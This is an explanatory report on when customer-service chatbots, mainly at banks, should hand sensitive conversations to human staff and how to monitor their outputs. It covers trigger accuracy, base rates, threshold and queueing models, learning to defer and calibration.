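# Handing Sensitive Chatbot Conversations to Human Staff, and Monitoring Chatbot Outputs After Release

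## What escalation and output monitoring are

Many companies let an AI assistant, a program that converses in ordinary language, answer customers before staff do. Escalation, also called handoff, means passing control of a live conversation from the assistant to a person. Output monitoring means checking what a released assistant says to real users, during or after the conversation. Both matter most in sensitive conversations, where a wrong, slow or cold reply could do serious harm because of the topic, the customer's state or what is at stake.

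### A disputed charge

Suppose Ruth opens the chat window in her bank's app late one evening and writes that the bank has charged her $35 for a returned payment. She had deposited money the day before, and she wants the fee back. The assistant replies that the bank does not refund such fees. This is false, because the bank's terms let customers contest them within 60 days. Ruth answers that this is the third fee this month and that she can't cope any more. The assistant apologises for the inconvenience and links to the bank's list of fees. Ruth types "ok" and closes the app.

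A trigger is the rule or signal that starts an escalation, such as a customer's request for a person, a listed topic, or a score from a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories). Ruth never asks for a person, so a rule based on requests would not fire. A rule for disputes might fire on her first message, unless it depends on the word "dispute", which she does not use. A list of words like "suicide" would miss her last remark. A distress classifier would probably give that remark a middling score, which would start a handoff only if the bank had set the threshold low enough.

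Her meaning is uncertain in any case, since she may be fed up with the bank or in danger. *Banks' role in suicide prevention* (Bond, 2026), a policy note from the UK charity Money and Mental Health, gives "this is just too hard" as an example of a veiled remark that bank staff struggle to interpret. Many customers disclose even less. The note cites research for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, in which 58% of customers in vulnerable circumstances had told none of their financial providers. A trigger that relies only on the text of a chat cannot help these customers.

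If a trigger fires, the assistant stops replying and a staff member takes over, ideally one who can see the transcript. That person can ask Ruth what she meant and open the dispute. If no trigger fires, the bank has only a record of a short chat that Ruth closed herself.

At least one real bank has handled a similar conversation well. *What connects broccoli, AI and good practice?* (Stevens, 2026) describes a test by Money and Mental Health in which a mystery shopper told a bank's chatbot that a mental health problem was affecting their spending. The chatbot passed the shopper to an adviser within about a minute. The shopper did not want to use the phone, so the adviser transferred the chat to a specialist team. This was a single test, at a bank the charity had worked with for years, and the shopper's disclosure was much plainer than Ruth's.

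### What counts as escalation

In an escalation, a person takes over the conversation. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied a system at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, in which a worker who stepped into an assistant's chat became fully responsible for completing it. Several other safeguards look similar from outside but give the customer no person to talk to.

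Referral is the most common of these. The assistant gives the contact details of outside help, such as a crisis line, and no person joins the conversation. Bond calls this signposting and doubts that it is enough, since a customer who has just managed to speak about suicidal thoughts may find it impossible to start again with a stranger. She recommends "warm" referral, in which bank staff help the customer reach the other service. If the customer is talking to an assistant, the conversation has to be escalated to staff first.

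A refusal is not escalation, because the assistant declines a request, such as one for instructions on self-harm, but the user stays in the chat with it. It is also not escalation when a company moves the conversation to a different model, as OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes for some sensitive chats.

Notifying a relative brings in a person from outside the company and the chat. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one such scheme. An adult user names a contact in advance, and the contact must accept. When automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact. A small team of trained people, who never speak to the user, then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives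 a brief message that includes none of the transcript.

Calling the emergency services is a further step for cases of imminent danger. Fitch (2017), in *Customers who are thinking about suicide*, includes it in BLAKE, a protocol for debt-collection staff (breathe, listen, ask, keep safe, end). Bond (2026) gives a version in which the E stands for escalating internally or seeking help.

Companies escalate for three reasons, and each calls for different staff. Sometimes the assistant cannot solve the problem. Ruth's fee, for example, requires someone with the authority to open a dispute and return money, but not someone especially good at comforting people. Sometimes the customer is upset and needs someone with time and some freedom to put things right. Sometimes the customer may be in danger and needs someone with training that many service staff lack. In the survey of UK debt-collection staff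 that Fitch reports, 25% were unsure what to do with a suicidal customer and 37% thought their training insufficient.

Taobao's system had automated monitors for the first two reasons. One checked whether a customer's request had moved beyond what the assistant could handle, and the other checked for frustration and other negative emotions. Wang and colleagues counted 11,069 supervised chats. Alerts from the first monitor led to a handoff in 44.1% of them, and alerts from the second in 8.6%. The supervising worker stepped in without an alert in another 12.3%, and the assistant finished the remaining 35% alone. Neither monitor was designed to detect danger, so a customer at risk would have triggered one only if their wording also registered as a negative emotion or an unfamiliar request.

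The workers who took over those chats were freelancers on piece rates, and workers in the trial had an average of about three chats open at once. According to Bond, the specialist support teams that UK banks use for vulnerable customers have more training and a mandate to find individual solutions, and the banks do not judge them by call-handling times. Sending Ruth to a freelancer like those in the chats would count as an escalation and might well get her fee refunded, but it would be a poor answer to her last remark.

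Specialist teams have limits too. Bond warns that understaffed teams leave customers on hold. Fitch points out that people often disclose suicidal thoughts because they trust a particular person, and that trust does not easily pass to whoever takes over the call. He therefore wants frontline staff to have some skill in these conversations.

### Output monitoring

Companies test assistants before release, but tests cannot cover everything customers will bring. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, add that a system's performance may change when a company uses it in a new context or connects it to other tools. They distinguish information about how people use a system from information about incidents and their effects. A bank with complete transcripts has usage information, but it may still not know whether Ruth recovered her money.

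Monitoring can happen before a reply is sent, during the conversation, or after it ends. A check before sending compares the assistant's draft reply with a source or a rule. In Ruth's chat, it could have stopped the false statement about refunds, but it would have slightly delayed every message. An alert during the conversation can start an escalation, as Taobao's monitors did, and might have caught the remark about not coping. A review of the finished conversation could find both failures. It would come too late to help Ruth that evening, but the bank could still contact her and correct the assistant for the next customer.

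A reviewer's findings depend on which conversations are reviewed and what questions are asked about them. Companies increasingly give this work to an LLM judge, a language model that scores or flags conversations. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) reproduces questions of this kind for judging contact centre agents. One is whether the agent avoided helping the customer. The instructions for another, about the customer's experience, are to answer yes if the customer seemed positive or neutral, with no sign of dissatisfaction at the end. Ruth's last word was "ok", so her conversation passes on a literal reading of that instruction.

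Bond describes the same weakness in telephone service. She worries that a bank will discover a customer's suicidal remarks only during a quality check, while listening to calls or after a complaint, when it is too late to help.

### Why most alarms are false

Four quantities describe how well a trigger or monitor works. Sensitivity is the share of conversations needing attention that it flags. Specificity is the share of conversations not needing attention that it leaves unflagged. The base rate is the share of all conversations that need attention, and the positive predictive value is the share of flagged conversations that need attention.

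Suppose 15 of the bank's 10,000 conversations involve a customer at risk of suicide. This 0.15% base rate is taken from OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate is for users of a general-purpose assistant, so it is only a stand-in for a bank's conversations. Suppose also that the trigger used to find these customers has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%.

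| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed attention | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Did not need attention | 100 | 9,885 | 9,985 |
| Total | 112 | 9,888 | 10,000 |

The trigger is right about 99% of the conversations, yet only 12 of its 112 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of about 11%. The cause is the base rate. One per cent of a very large group of untroubled customers is far more people than 80% of a tiny group in danger. In general:

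positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

If the bank used an equally accurate trigger to detect something more common, such as customer anger in 5% of conversations, 400 of 495 flags (81%) would be correct. One can therefore learn very little from a vendor's claim of "99% accuracy" without knowing what the trigger is meant to detect and how often it occurs.

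Whether 11% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. If a trained member of staff spends five minutes on each, the 112 flags take a little over nine hours, which seems a reasonable use of staff time to reach 12 people in danger. If each flag sent a message straight to a relative, about eight families would get a false alarm for every correct one. Human review before notification, as in OpenAI's scheme, therefore seems sensible. At a million chats a day, which Taobao reaches during big promotions, the same rates would produce 11,200 flags and 300 missed customers.

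The three missed conversations are hard to find later. A reviewer who reads 500 of the 9,888 unflagged chats, chosen at random, has about a one in seven chance of finding any of the three. A bank that reviews only flagged chats will never see them and cannot calculate its sensitivity.

### Consumer harm, and what the deflection rate hides

Consumer harm here means a customer's loss of money, rights, time, privacy, or mental or physical health. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) that drew on customers' complaints, covers most of these harms. Wrong answers can lead customers to incur fees or choose a worse product. A chatbot that recognises a dispute only when it is phrased in certain words can keep customers from exercising their legal rights. Customers lose hours in "doom loops", repetitive exchanges with no way to reach a person.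 Chat logs hold personal and financial details that thieves can steal. Monitoring carries this risk too, because it requires a company to keep conversations and read them.

Ruth has lost $35, and once the 60 days run out, she may also lose her right to contest it. The harm to her health is harder to establish. Bond reports that in a survey of adults in England, 21% of people with problem debt had ever attempted suicide, compared with 7% of people without it. This association cannot show how one fee or one cold reply affects anyone, but it gives banks a reason to expect that some routine questions about money will come from people in crisis.

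The deflection rate, one of the most common measures of an assistant's success, does not reflect any of this damage. It is the share of contacts that never reach staff, whether the assistant solved the problem or the customer gave up, so Ruth's chat raises it.

Evidence from text-based contact centres with human agents suggests that the error could be large. In *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers*, Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2025) looked for customers who wrote while waiting in the queue but wrote nothing once an agent was free. These customers may have left, or they may have read the agent's answer and not replied. Across 17 companies, such ambiguous cases made up between 3% and 70% of conversations, with an average of 22%. At one telecommunications company, a model using the chat text classed about half of them as customers who had left. As far as the researchers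 know, companies count all these ambiguous cases as served. Automated phone menus have the same problem, and the paper cites an estimate that 17% of callers to one menu abandoned it.

The people who give up may also be those with the most to lose. The Payments Association's *How AI-powered banking tools are failing vulnerable customers* reports a 2026 survey of 2,000 UK adults. In it, 17% of vulnerable respondents had left a banking or payment task incomplete, compared with 5% of other respondents. This evidence is suggestive at most, because an industry body commissioned the survey and the question covered more than chatbots.

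Counting repeat contacts, where a customer returns with the same problem within a set time, corrects part of the error. Wang and colleagues used a seven-day limit and found that 43% of all chats in their data led to another contact. But a customer who gives up does not come back either, so the unsolved problem looks solved on both measures.

CMS's *FCA Review*, a law firm's summary of good practice that the FCA published in July 2026, describes a company that introduced in-app chat with AI routing and cut its average first response time from 22 hours to under two minutes. Its chatbot also used keywords to spot signs of vulnerability. The faster response time does not show how many vulnerable customers the keywords missed. TLT's *FCA raises the bar on Consumer Duty outcomes monitoring* reports the regulator's warning that collecting data and listing metrics is not enough.

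Several kinds of evidence are relevant to escalation and output monitoring. Theory can help identify when a handoff is worthwhile, if its assumptions hold. Tests on labelled conversations measure how many cases a trigger catches and how many false alarms it raises. Experiments and surveys show how customers respond to being transferred to staff, and field experiments show whether handoffs change results in a working service. Company accounts describe what firms do, but the firms choose what to include. Audits of real conversations show what assistants tell people, while complaints and court cases establish that a harm has happened but not how often. The legal record sets out companies' legal duties to their customers.

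## Theory: when a conversation should pass to a person

A company can decide whether to escalate a conversation by comparing the harm a person is likely to prevent with the cost of the handoff. Let p be the chance that the conversation needs a person, L the loss if the assistant keeps a conversation that needs one, r the share of that loss a person can prevent, and c the cost of the handoff.

### The threshold rule

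If the assistant keeps the conversation, the expected loss is pL. If a person takes over, the expected loss falls to p(1 − r)L, but someone has to pay c. The handoff is worthwhile when the loss it prevents, prL, is larger than c. Dividing both sides by rL gives the rule:

escalate when p > c ÷ (rL)

Suppose a handoff costs Ruth's bank $8 in staff time, a mishandled conversation costs the customer $400 in fees, lost rights and wasted hours, and a person can prevent half of that loss. The bank should then escalate any conversation with at least a 4% chance of being mishandled, which is 8 ÷ (0.5 × 400), even though 24 of every 25 conversations escalated at that threshold would not have needed a person. A trigger with a positive predictive value of only 11% would still save more than it costs.

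The threshold is sensitive to r. If help comes so late that a person can prevent only a tenth of the loss, the threshold rises to 20%, and the 11% trigger costs more than it saves. The threshold also depends on the stakes. If Ruth could lose only her $35 fee, and a person were certain to recover it, the threshold would be 23%.

Ruth may need a person for more than one reason, and the bank should add up the losses a person could prevent across all of them. Suppose a handoff costs $8 and is expected to save $5 on her fee and $4 on her distress. Neither saving justifies the handoff alone, but together they do, provided one member of staff can deal with both. If the bank tested disputes and distress against separate thresholds, it would leave her with the assistant.

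### What the firm pays and what the customer loses

In this rule, L includes every loss, whoever bears it. A bank deciding in its own interest would count only the part it bears through refunds, complaints and lost business. If the bank bears a quarter of the loss, its L is $100 and its threshold is 8 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 16%.

The two interests conflict when p is between 4% and 16%. At 10%, for instance, a handoff costs $8 and prevents an expected loss of $20. Only $5 of that loss would have fallen on the bank, so the bank saves money by leaving the customer with the assistant. More generally, a firm that bears a share s of the loss has a threshold of c ÷ (srL), so compensation and fines can change its behaviour without anyone telling it when to escalate. A manager judged only on deflection rate has even less reason to escalate than the bank does.

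The $8 covers staff time but not the time the customer spends waiting, and this omission has the opposite effect. A firm has little reason to count that waiting time either.

### When staff are already busy

A fixed c makes sense only if a member of staff is free. Otherwise every escalation lengthens the queue for someone else. Erlang C, a standard formula from the theory of telephone queues, gives the average wait. Let λ be the number of escalations an hour, n the number of staff, μ the number of cases each can handle in an hour, and a = λ ÷ μ. The chance that a customer has to wait at all is

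C = [(aⁿ ÷ n!) × n ÷ (n − a)] ÷ [1 + a + a² ÷ 2! + … + aⁿ⁻¹ ÷ (n − 1)! + (aⁿ ÷ n!) × n ÷ (n − a)]

and the average wait, counting those who do not wait, is

W = C ÷ (nμ − λ)

The denominator of the second fraction is the team's spare capacity. Six staff who each handle six cases an hour can handle 36 in total. If 30 cases are escalated an hour, the team has room for six more, and if 35 are escalated, it has room for one.

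| Escalations an hour | Staff | Chance of waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 59% | 6 minutes |
| 35 | 6 | 92% | 55 minutes |
| 35 | 7 | 56% | 5 minutes |

A more sensitive trigger can therefore delay help for the people who need it. Suppose a fifth of escalated customers need a person. At 30 escalations an hour, the wait is six minutes and r is 0.5, so staff prevent $1,200 of loss (6 × 0.5 × $400) at a cost of $240. At 35 an hour, the wait is 55 minutes and r is 0.1, so they prevent $280 (7 × 0.1 × $400) at a cost of $280. With the more sensitive trigger, staff see one more customer in need each hour, but the service's net benefit falls from $960 an hour to zero.

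Each of the five extra customers had a 20% chance of needing a person, far above the 4% threshold, so the simple rule would have escalated all five. But that rule does not account for the delay to others. On these figures, each extra escalation adds nearly six hours to the combined waiting time of everyone in the queue.

These numbers are rough because Erlang C assumes that customers arrive at random, that handling times follow a particular distribution and that nobody gives up. In a real chat queue some people leave, which shortens the wait for the rest. The 55 minutes is also a long-run average, and a single busy evening would end before the queue had fully built up. On the other hand, the formula does not account for any decline in the quality of help when staff are overloaded. *Gatekeeping under Congestion* (Freeman, Robinson and Scholtes, 2020) cites a series of studies that found both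 delays and worse service when specialists had heavy workloads.

The table shows that a seventh member of staff would solve the problem. If the bank can't hire one, it can put urgent cases first. Suppose it marks five of the 35 customers an hour as urgent, and staff who finish a case always take urgent customers next. The urgent customers wait about two minutes on average, and the others wait 64. If the bank marks 25 of the 35 as urgent, those 25 still wait only about five minutes, but the other ten wait three hours.

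Priority is thus a good reply to the queueing objection for customers whom the bank recognises as urgent. But it does not help the bank recognise them, and a customer in danger who is mistakenly put in the ordinary queue waits 64 minutes, compared with 55 in a single queue.

Another reply is to let the threshold rise and fall with the length of the queue. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) gives such a rule for social media posts, which an algorithm can keep, remove or send to human reviewers. The rule sends a post for review when the expected loss from relying on the algorithm exceeds the delay that the review would impose on other posts, estimated from the number of similar posts already waiting. The basic version requires knowing how often each type of post is harmful and how harmful it is.

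Lykouris and Weng prove that, when some posts stay visible for a long time, this rule loses much less than relying only on the algorithm or only on reviewers. They also criticise the common practice of reviewing every post that scores between two fixed thresholds, which sends reviewers too many posts when they are busy and too few when they are idle. It can also waste reviewers' time on posts whose average harm is borderline but predictable, when human review is more useful for a type of post that is usually harmless but occasionally very harmful. Short, vague remarks like Ruth's are the obvious counterpart in customer service.

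### Gatekeeper models

Researchers in operations management have studied a similar problem for two decades. In their models, a first-stage gatekeeper either solves a problem or passes it to an expert. In an early example, *Staffing and routing in a two-tier call centre*, Hasija, Pinker and Shumsky (2005) looked for the staffing levels and referral rates that minimise the combined cost of staff, waiting and "mistreatment". The mistreatment cost roughly corresponds to L.

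Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2025), in *Customer Service Operations*, bring chatbots into this framework. They begin with a human agent who works through a fixed list of solutions, each with a known handling time and chance of success. After a failed attempt, the agent can try the next solution or transfer the customer to an expert. In a "warm" transfer, the agent stays to introduce the customer and explain the problem. In a "cold" transfer, the agent puts the customer in the expert's queue, which frees the agent sooner but takes more of the expert's time. The agent can see whether another customer has arrived and whether an expert is free.

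Those two facts create four situations with three possible actions in each, so there are 81 possible rules after every failed attempt. Dada and colleagues prove that only 11 can ever be optimal, and that any one firm needs to consider at most four. Part of the reasoning is that if an agent should keep working on a problem when another customer has just arrived, the agent should also do so when nobody has, because a transfer then gains less. They also prove that cold transfers, which make customers start again with someone new, become more profitable for the firm once profit per unit of time passes a certain level. An agent's time is then worth more than the expert time that a warm transfer would save.

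The paper also studies thresholds, but here a threshold is the number of failed attempts after which the agent always transfers. Dada and colleagues prove that such a policy is optimal if the attempts do not become too slow, relative to their chance of success, as the agent moves down the list. Without that condition, the evidence is only numerical. They generated 1.2 million random cases for each list length from three to six attempts, and a threshold policy was optimal in over 95% of them and nearly optimal in the others. In a separate calculation with room for six waiting customers, transferring once the queue was half full earned close to the maximum profit. This supports simple rules that respond to congestion, although nobody has proved that half full is the right point in general.

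The model of the chatbot is simpler. The chatbot serves any number of customers at once, tries everything its developers have trained it to do, and then makes a cold transfer. The firm chooses how much training to pay for, and each further improvement costs more than the last. Customers choose between the chatbot, a human agent and going elsewhere, and their choice reflects their dislike of automation and transfers.

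Dada and colleagues then calculated the most profitable design in 12 invented scenarios. With cheap training and medium or high wages, the firm employed no human gatekeepers and trained the chatbot to solve 90% of requests. With expensive training and low wages, it used seven agents and no chatbot. In one intermediate case, the best design without a chatbot had three agents who transferred every customer after one failed attempt. Adding a chatbot and changing nothing else raised profit by 41%. Profit rose again when the agents stopped transferring customers and kept working on each problem until it was solved, and the best design had two agents working that way. A chatbot can therefore improve human service if the firm lets staff use the time it frees to finish solving customers' problems. The calculation shows that this is possible but doesn't measure how often firms do it.

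The framework applies less well to sensitive conversations, because in it the chatbot transfers every request it fails to solve, and the expert always succeeds. Ruth's assistant gave a false answer, and nothing registered it as a failure. Poor service matters in the framework only because it drives customers away, so it costs the firm nothing when a customer loses money without realising it or has no other bank to go to.

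The model also requires the firm to know each success rate in advance. *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, July 2026) drops that requirement. In its model, requests of several types arrive one at a time, and the firm sends each either to the chatbot or straight to a human agent's queue. The firm has to learn from results how good the chatbot is at each type and how quickly the agent works.

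Their policy starts from optimistic guesses and corrects them as results come in. It switches the chatbot on for a type of request once that type's queue, weighted by its importance and the chatbot's estimated success rate, passes a set level. The agent serves whichever queue is largest after weighting by importance and estimated speed. Montanari and colleagues prove that, if the system has some spare capacity, the total loss from having to learn grows roughly with the square root of the number of requests, so the loss per request shrinks towards zero. In simulations with five invented types of request, the policy did better than always or never using the chatbot.

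If the policy were applied to users in distress, it would turn to the chatbot sooner for the requests that matter most, because a heavier weight on a type of request increases the penalty for a backlog of that type. That would be a bad way to treat someone who has just mentioned suicide, although it is sensible if a failed chatbot attempt does no harm, as the model assumes. The model also penalises only the requests still unresolved at the end of the period, so a customer who waits three hours and then gets help adds nothing to the penalty. It has a single human agent and, like the gatekeeper framework, assumes that the firm notices every chatbot failure.

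### How human gatekeepers decide

The models describe what a gatekeeper should do. In practice, gatekeepers respond to workload and to incentives, and the two responses differ in quality. *Gatekeepers at Work* (Freeman, Savva and Scholtes, 2017) found that complex cases in a maternity unit were 14.2% more likely to go to a physician-led delivery when the midwives' workload was very high than when it was very low.

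*The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* (Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, 2021) begins with the call centre of a US bank. In 2018 the bank introduced a scorecard that tied bonuses and shifts partly to transfers, which was meant to discourage staff from passing on requests they could settle quickly. For calls about access to online banking, the median agent's transfer rate fell from 13.6% in the six months before the change to 8.9% in the six months after. This comparison cannot show whether staff had been transferring too many calls before the change or were transferring too few afterwards.

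To find out how people weigh such incentives, Hathaway and colleagues ran experiments in which online participants played an agent. The first attempt at each request succeeded half the time. If it failed, the participant could spend longer on a second attempt that was certain to work, or transfer the request and start a new one. Participants earned 100 points for every solved request, and some also lost 10 points for each transfer. The researchers adjusted the handling times so that they could compare participants for whom a transfer was equally worthwhile after accounting for the penalty. The penalty still lowered the transfer rate by about 14 percentage points.

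In a second experiment, the queue was sometimes empty. Participants transferred more when someone was waiting, as they should, and showed no systematic bias in how strongly they reacted. The researchers think the difference most likely arises because a penalty prompts a mental shortcut towards avoiding transfers. The gap almost disappeared when the right choice was much more profitable than the wrong one.

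These were short games that paid an average of about $4, and no customer could be harmed. Still, they are a reason to be careful with targets for reducing escalations. A firm that charges its staff a small amount for each transfer may reduce transfers more than it intended. Showing staff the length of the queue seems a safer way to influence them.

*Algorithmic Gatekeeping*, an undated working paper from the business school INSEAD, examines when a firm should take the decision away from people. A human gatekeeper can pick up cues that never reach the company's data, such as hesitation. Because the firm can't verify those cues, it can't stop the gatekeeper from referring too many or too few customers for reasons of their own. Giving the decision to an algorithm removes this distortion but also loses the cues. In the simplest case, the algorithm does better when the distortion is larger than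 the standard deviation of the information that only people can pick up. By that reasoning, automatic routing is riskiest for a bank in conversations like Ruth's, where much depends on what she meant, unless the bank's bonuses already discourage staff from passing such customers on.

### Learning to defer

An assistant's developers can also train a model to make this decision. In learning to defer, a model learns to answer cases while also learning which ones to leave to a person. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces the idea to work in the 1950s on classifiers that could decline to answer. The newer method also accounts for how well the person would do. In its basic form, the system defers whenever the person's chance of being right is at least as high as the model's.

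This is the threshold rule in another form. Suppose the assistant would be wrong with probability p, a member of staff would be wrong with probability q, and an error causes a loss L. Deferring reduces the expected loss by (p − q)L and costs c. Since a person removes a share r = (p − q) ÷ p of the expected loss, the condition for deferring is again prL > c. The basic form sets c to zero and treats all errors as equally serious. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reviews more general versions, which allow a different cost for each case and each expert. A bank would need those versions because mistaking a crisis for a minor complaint is far worse than the reverse.

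Unlike a hand-written trigger, the system can learn where people help. If the assistant is unsure about an obscure tax question and the staff know no more, a transfer achieves nothing. To learn this, however, the system needs examples of how staff handled the same kinds of case. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) points out that existing methods need large amounts of data labelled by every expert, and retraining when the experts change. The paper's alternative chooses an expert according to which answers remain plausible given the model's output. In image classification tests, it needed up to 91.3% fewer labels per expert. That reduction may not carry over to customer conversations, where the right answer is often a matter of judgement.

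Staff also label only the conversations that reach them, so a bank that never escalates a certain kind of remark won't learn that it should. Lykouris and Weng address this by occasionally sending reviewers a post just to get its label, with at most one such post in the queue at a time. A bank could similarly have staff read a few unflagged chats, chosen from those where the trigger's decision is most uncertain.

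### Calibration

Whichever method a company uses, the rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 4% of the conversations given a 4% chance of needing a person do need one. Many classifiers are not calibrated in live use. Suppose developers train one on equal numbers of dangerous and ordinary conversations, and it is perfectly calibrated on that mixture. If only 0.15% of live conversations are dangerous, a score of 95% corresponds to a true chance of about 2.8%. A bank that read the score as a probability would treat a conversation below the 4% threshold as almost certain to need a person.

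Correcting the average is not enough either. Suppose a trigger gives every conversation in a large group a 3% chance of needing a person, and 3% of them do, so the trigger is calibrated for the group as a whole. But if a tenth of the conversations have a 21% chance and the rest 1%, a bank with a 4% threshold will escalate none of them, even though that tenth includes most of the people who need help. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*. The part of the system that decides who handles a case must be calibrated finely enough to separate the cases where the person is better from those where the model is.

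They also show that this can be impossible. If staff use information that the system cannot observe, the system can only rely on how well they do on average across cases it cannot tell apart. A member of staff might learn from Ruth's bank records that she has just lost her job, or from asking her one question that she was only annoyed. If the assistant has neither fact, some wrong handoffs and some missed ones will remain however much data the bank collects. Letting the assistant ask Ruth what she meant would reduce the error. Giving it access to her records would too, but would also reduce her privacy.

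Human skill also changes, even within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. They trained systems to account for such changes and send fewer cases to a tiring expert. On images, X-rays and abusive posts, these systems beat ones that assumed constant skill, in most tests by one to four percentage points of accuracy or a comparable margin. The experts were mostly simulated, and Mou and colleagues warn that a company could use the same records to watch its workers. Still, the finding suggests that r may be lower than a bank's averages imply for a distressed customer who reaches staff at the end of a long shift.

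### Rare harm and late help

A price of $400 for a lost dispute is debatable but not absurd. The rule is harder to apply to danger to life. At a base rate of 0.15%, handing over every conversation at $8 each would pay for itself once rL passed $5,333. Even if a person could prevent only a tenth of the loss, any L above about $53,000 would be enough, and few people would value a life at less. Taken literally, the rule would require the bank to pass every customer to a person, which would make the trigger pointless.

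No bank has the staff for that, and if it tried, the queue would reduce r for everybody. For the rarest and worst harms, the bank therefore has to decide who gets the limited time of trained staff first, which requires a good ranking of conversations by how much a person could help. The bank can rank customers at risk of the same harm without putting a price on that harm. It still needs some estimate of L to decide how many trained people to employ, and a firm that bears a small share of the loss will tend to employ too few.

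Timing is a further difficulty because p and r often move in opposite directions as a conversation goes on. After Ruth's first message, the bank might put the chance that she needs a person at 6%. With r at 0.5, a handoff would prevent $12 of expected loss and is worth $8. After her last real message, the bank might raise that estimate to 15%. If she is about to close the app by then and r has fallen to 0.1, the handoff would prevent only $6. A trigger that waits for clear evidence will look more accurate in a test but may do less good. Researchers have begun to examine this possibility by measuring the effects of late intervention in working service centres.

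## Tests of handoff triggers on labelled conversations

The threshold rule depends on an estimate of how likely a conversation is to need a person, and in practice a trigger supplies it. Researchers test a trigger by collecting conversations, asking people to label the ones that need attention, and counting how often the trigger's output matches the labels.

### Types of trigger

Companies use eight main types of trigger, often several at once. The messages in the last column are invented, and a well-built trigger would handle some of them correctly.

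| Trigger | Input | When it fires | A message it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit request | The latest message | The customer asks for a person | "Did a real person decide this?" (a question about the decision) |
| Keyword | The words of the latest message | A listed word appears | "This app is killing me" (an idiom) |
| Topic or intent | The meaning of the latest message | It falls under a listed subject, such as bereavement | "Please take my husband's name off the account" (he has died, but she does not mention it) |
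| Repeated failure | The conversation so far | The same problem comes up a set number of times | "ok" (the customer has given up) |
| Low confidence | The model's estimate that its answer is right | The estimate falls below a set level | "Can I get this fee back?" (the assistant is confident and wrong) |
| Sentiment | The tone of the messages | Anger or frustration passes a set level | "Wonderful, a third fee" (sarcasm) |
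| Risk classifier | One message or several | The score for danger passes a set level | "My papers are in order and I won't need the account after Friday" (distress stated calmly) |
| LLM judge | The conversation and written instructions | The model finds that the instructions apply | "I'm so angry I could scream" (anger without danger) |

Even the first type now requires some interpretation. *To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question* (Yarullin, 2025) reports that most escalations from Fin, an assistant sold by the software company Intercom, start with something the customer writes rather than with the "Talk to a person" button.

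Keyword lists cost almost nothing to run and always give the same result for the same message, but they miss any term that isn't listed. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) includes test messages that use "unalive" for suicide and "relief lines" for self-harm scars. A company can add such terms, but slang changes, and each ordinary word added to the list causes more false alarms.

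Topic triggers avoid some of this by classifying what a message is about. Businesses using Intercom can have Fin label conversations by topic, sentiment and urgency, and use the labels as conditions for a handoff. The support assistant in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) attaches a reason code to each escalation, so its developers can look for missed handoffs in each risk category and language. But somebody has to think of the topic in advance, and customers do not always mention the fact that makes their request sensitive.

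A trigger for repeated failure has to track what happened earlier in the conversation. The customer-service system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) keeps running records of clarifying questions and requests for a person, and applies fixed rules to them to decide whether a handoff is appropriate. The records reset when the customer changes the subject, so that one problem does not affect the handling of another. This is sensible for solving problems, but a customer who has given up on one problem starts the next with less patience, which the reset records don't reflect.

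Of the eight triggers, low confidence is the closest to the theory of learning to defer, but it fails when the model misestimates its own accuracy. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that some language models overestimate their accuracy and others underestimate it, and that the direction also varies by subject. A company that changes models therefore has to retest its confidence threshold.

*Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) tested a related weakness with 400 simulated episodes, built from 40 handwritten cases. Each case had five versions: one with clean information, three with missing, outdated or contradictory information, and one in which a risk appeared late. Openly available models that were accurate on the clean versions often failed to escalate when they should have. Some answered despite a contradiction, and others hedged. A hedge is hardly better for a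 customer than a wrong answer, because it sounds careful but still brings no one to help. Instructing the models to attend to uncertainty could also backfire.

Sentiment triggers have improved since they relied on word lists. Wang and colleagues, who studied Taobao's monitors, note that dictionary methods often miss context and changes of mood during a chat, and they used a language model to measure sentiment instead. Better sentiment measurement does not help identify a customer who is calm but in danger, because the customer's tone does not reveal the danger.

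### Handoff as a prediction task

Until about 2020, researchers had no public data for testing when a chatbot should hand a conversation to staff. In *Time to Transfer*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2020) supplied 7,500 customer-service dialogues from Taobao, 3,500 about clothing and 4,000 about makeup. Five experts labelled every message "normal" or "transferable". A message was transferable if the customer asked for a person, received an unsatisfactory answer or expressed negative emotion, and sometimes if either side repeated itself.

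For each message, a model had to predict from the conversation up to that point whether the message was labelled as transferable to human staff. About 19% of messages were transferable, and more than nine in ten dialogues contained at least one. The proportion of transferable messages may be much lower in a live service, and a larger share of alarms would then be false.

Standard scores treat a handoff one message early as a complete mistake, though the customer might not mind at all. Liu and colleagues therefore proposed a score that gives partial credit for near misses. If a predicted handoff is d messages away from the nearest transferable one, it earns

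exp(−d² ÷ 2T²)

where T is the tolerance. With T = 1, a handoff one message out earns 0.61, and with T = 3 it earns 0.95. The score for a dialogue is the average over all predicted handoffs. If a dialogue has no transferable messages, the model scores 1 for predicting none and 0 for predicting any.

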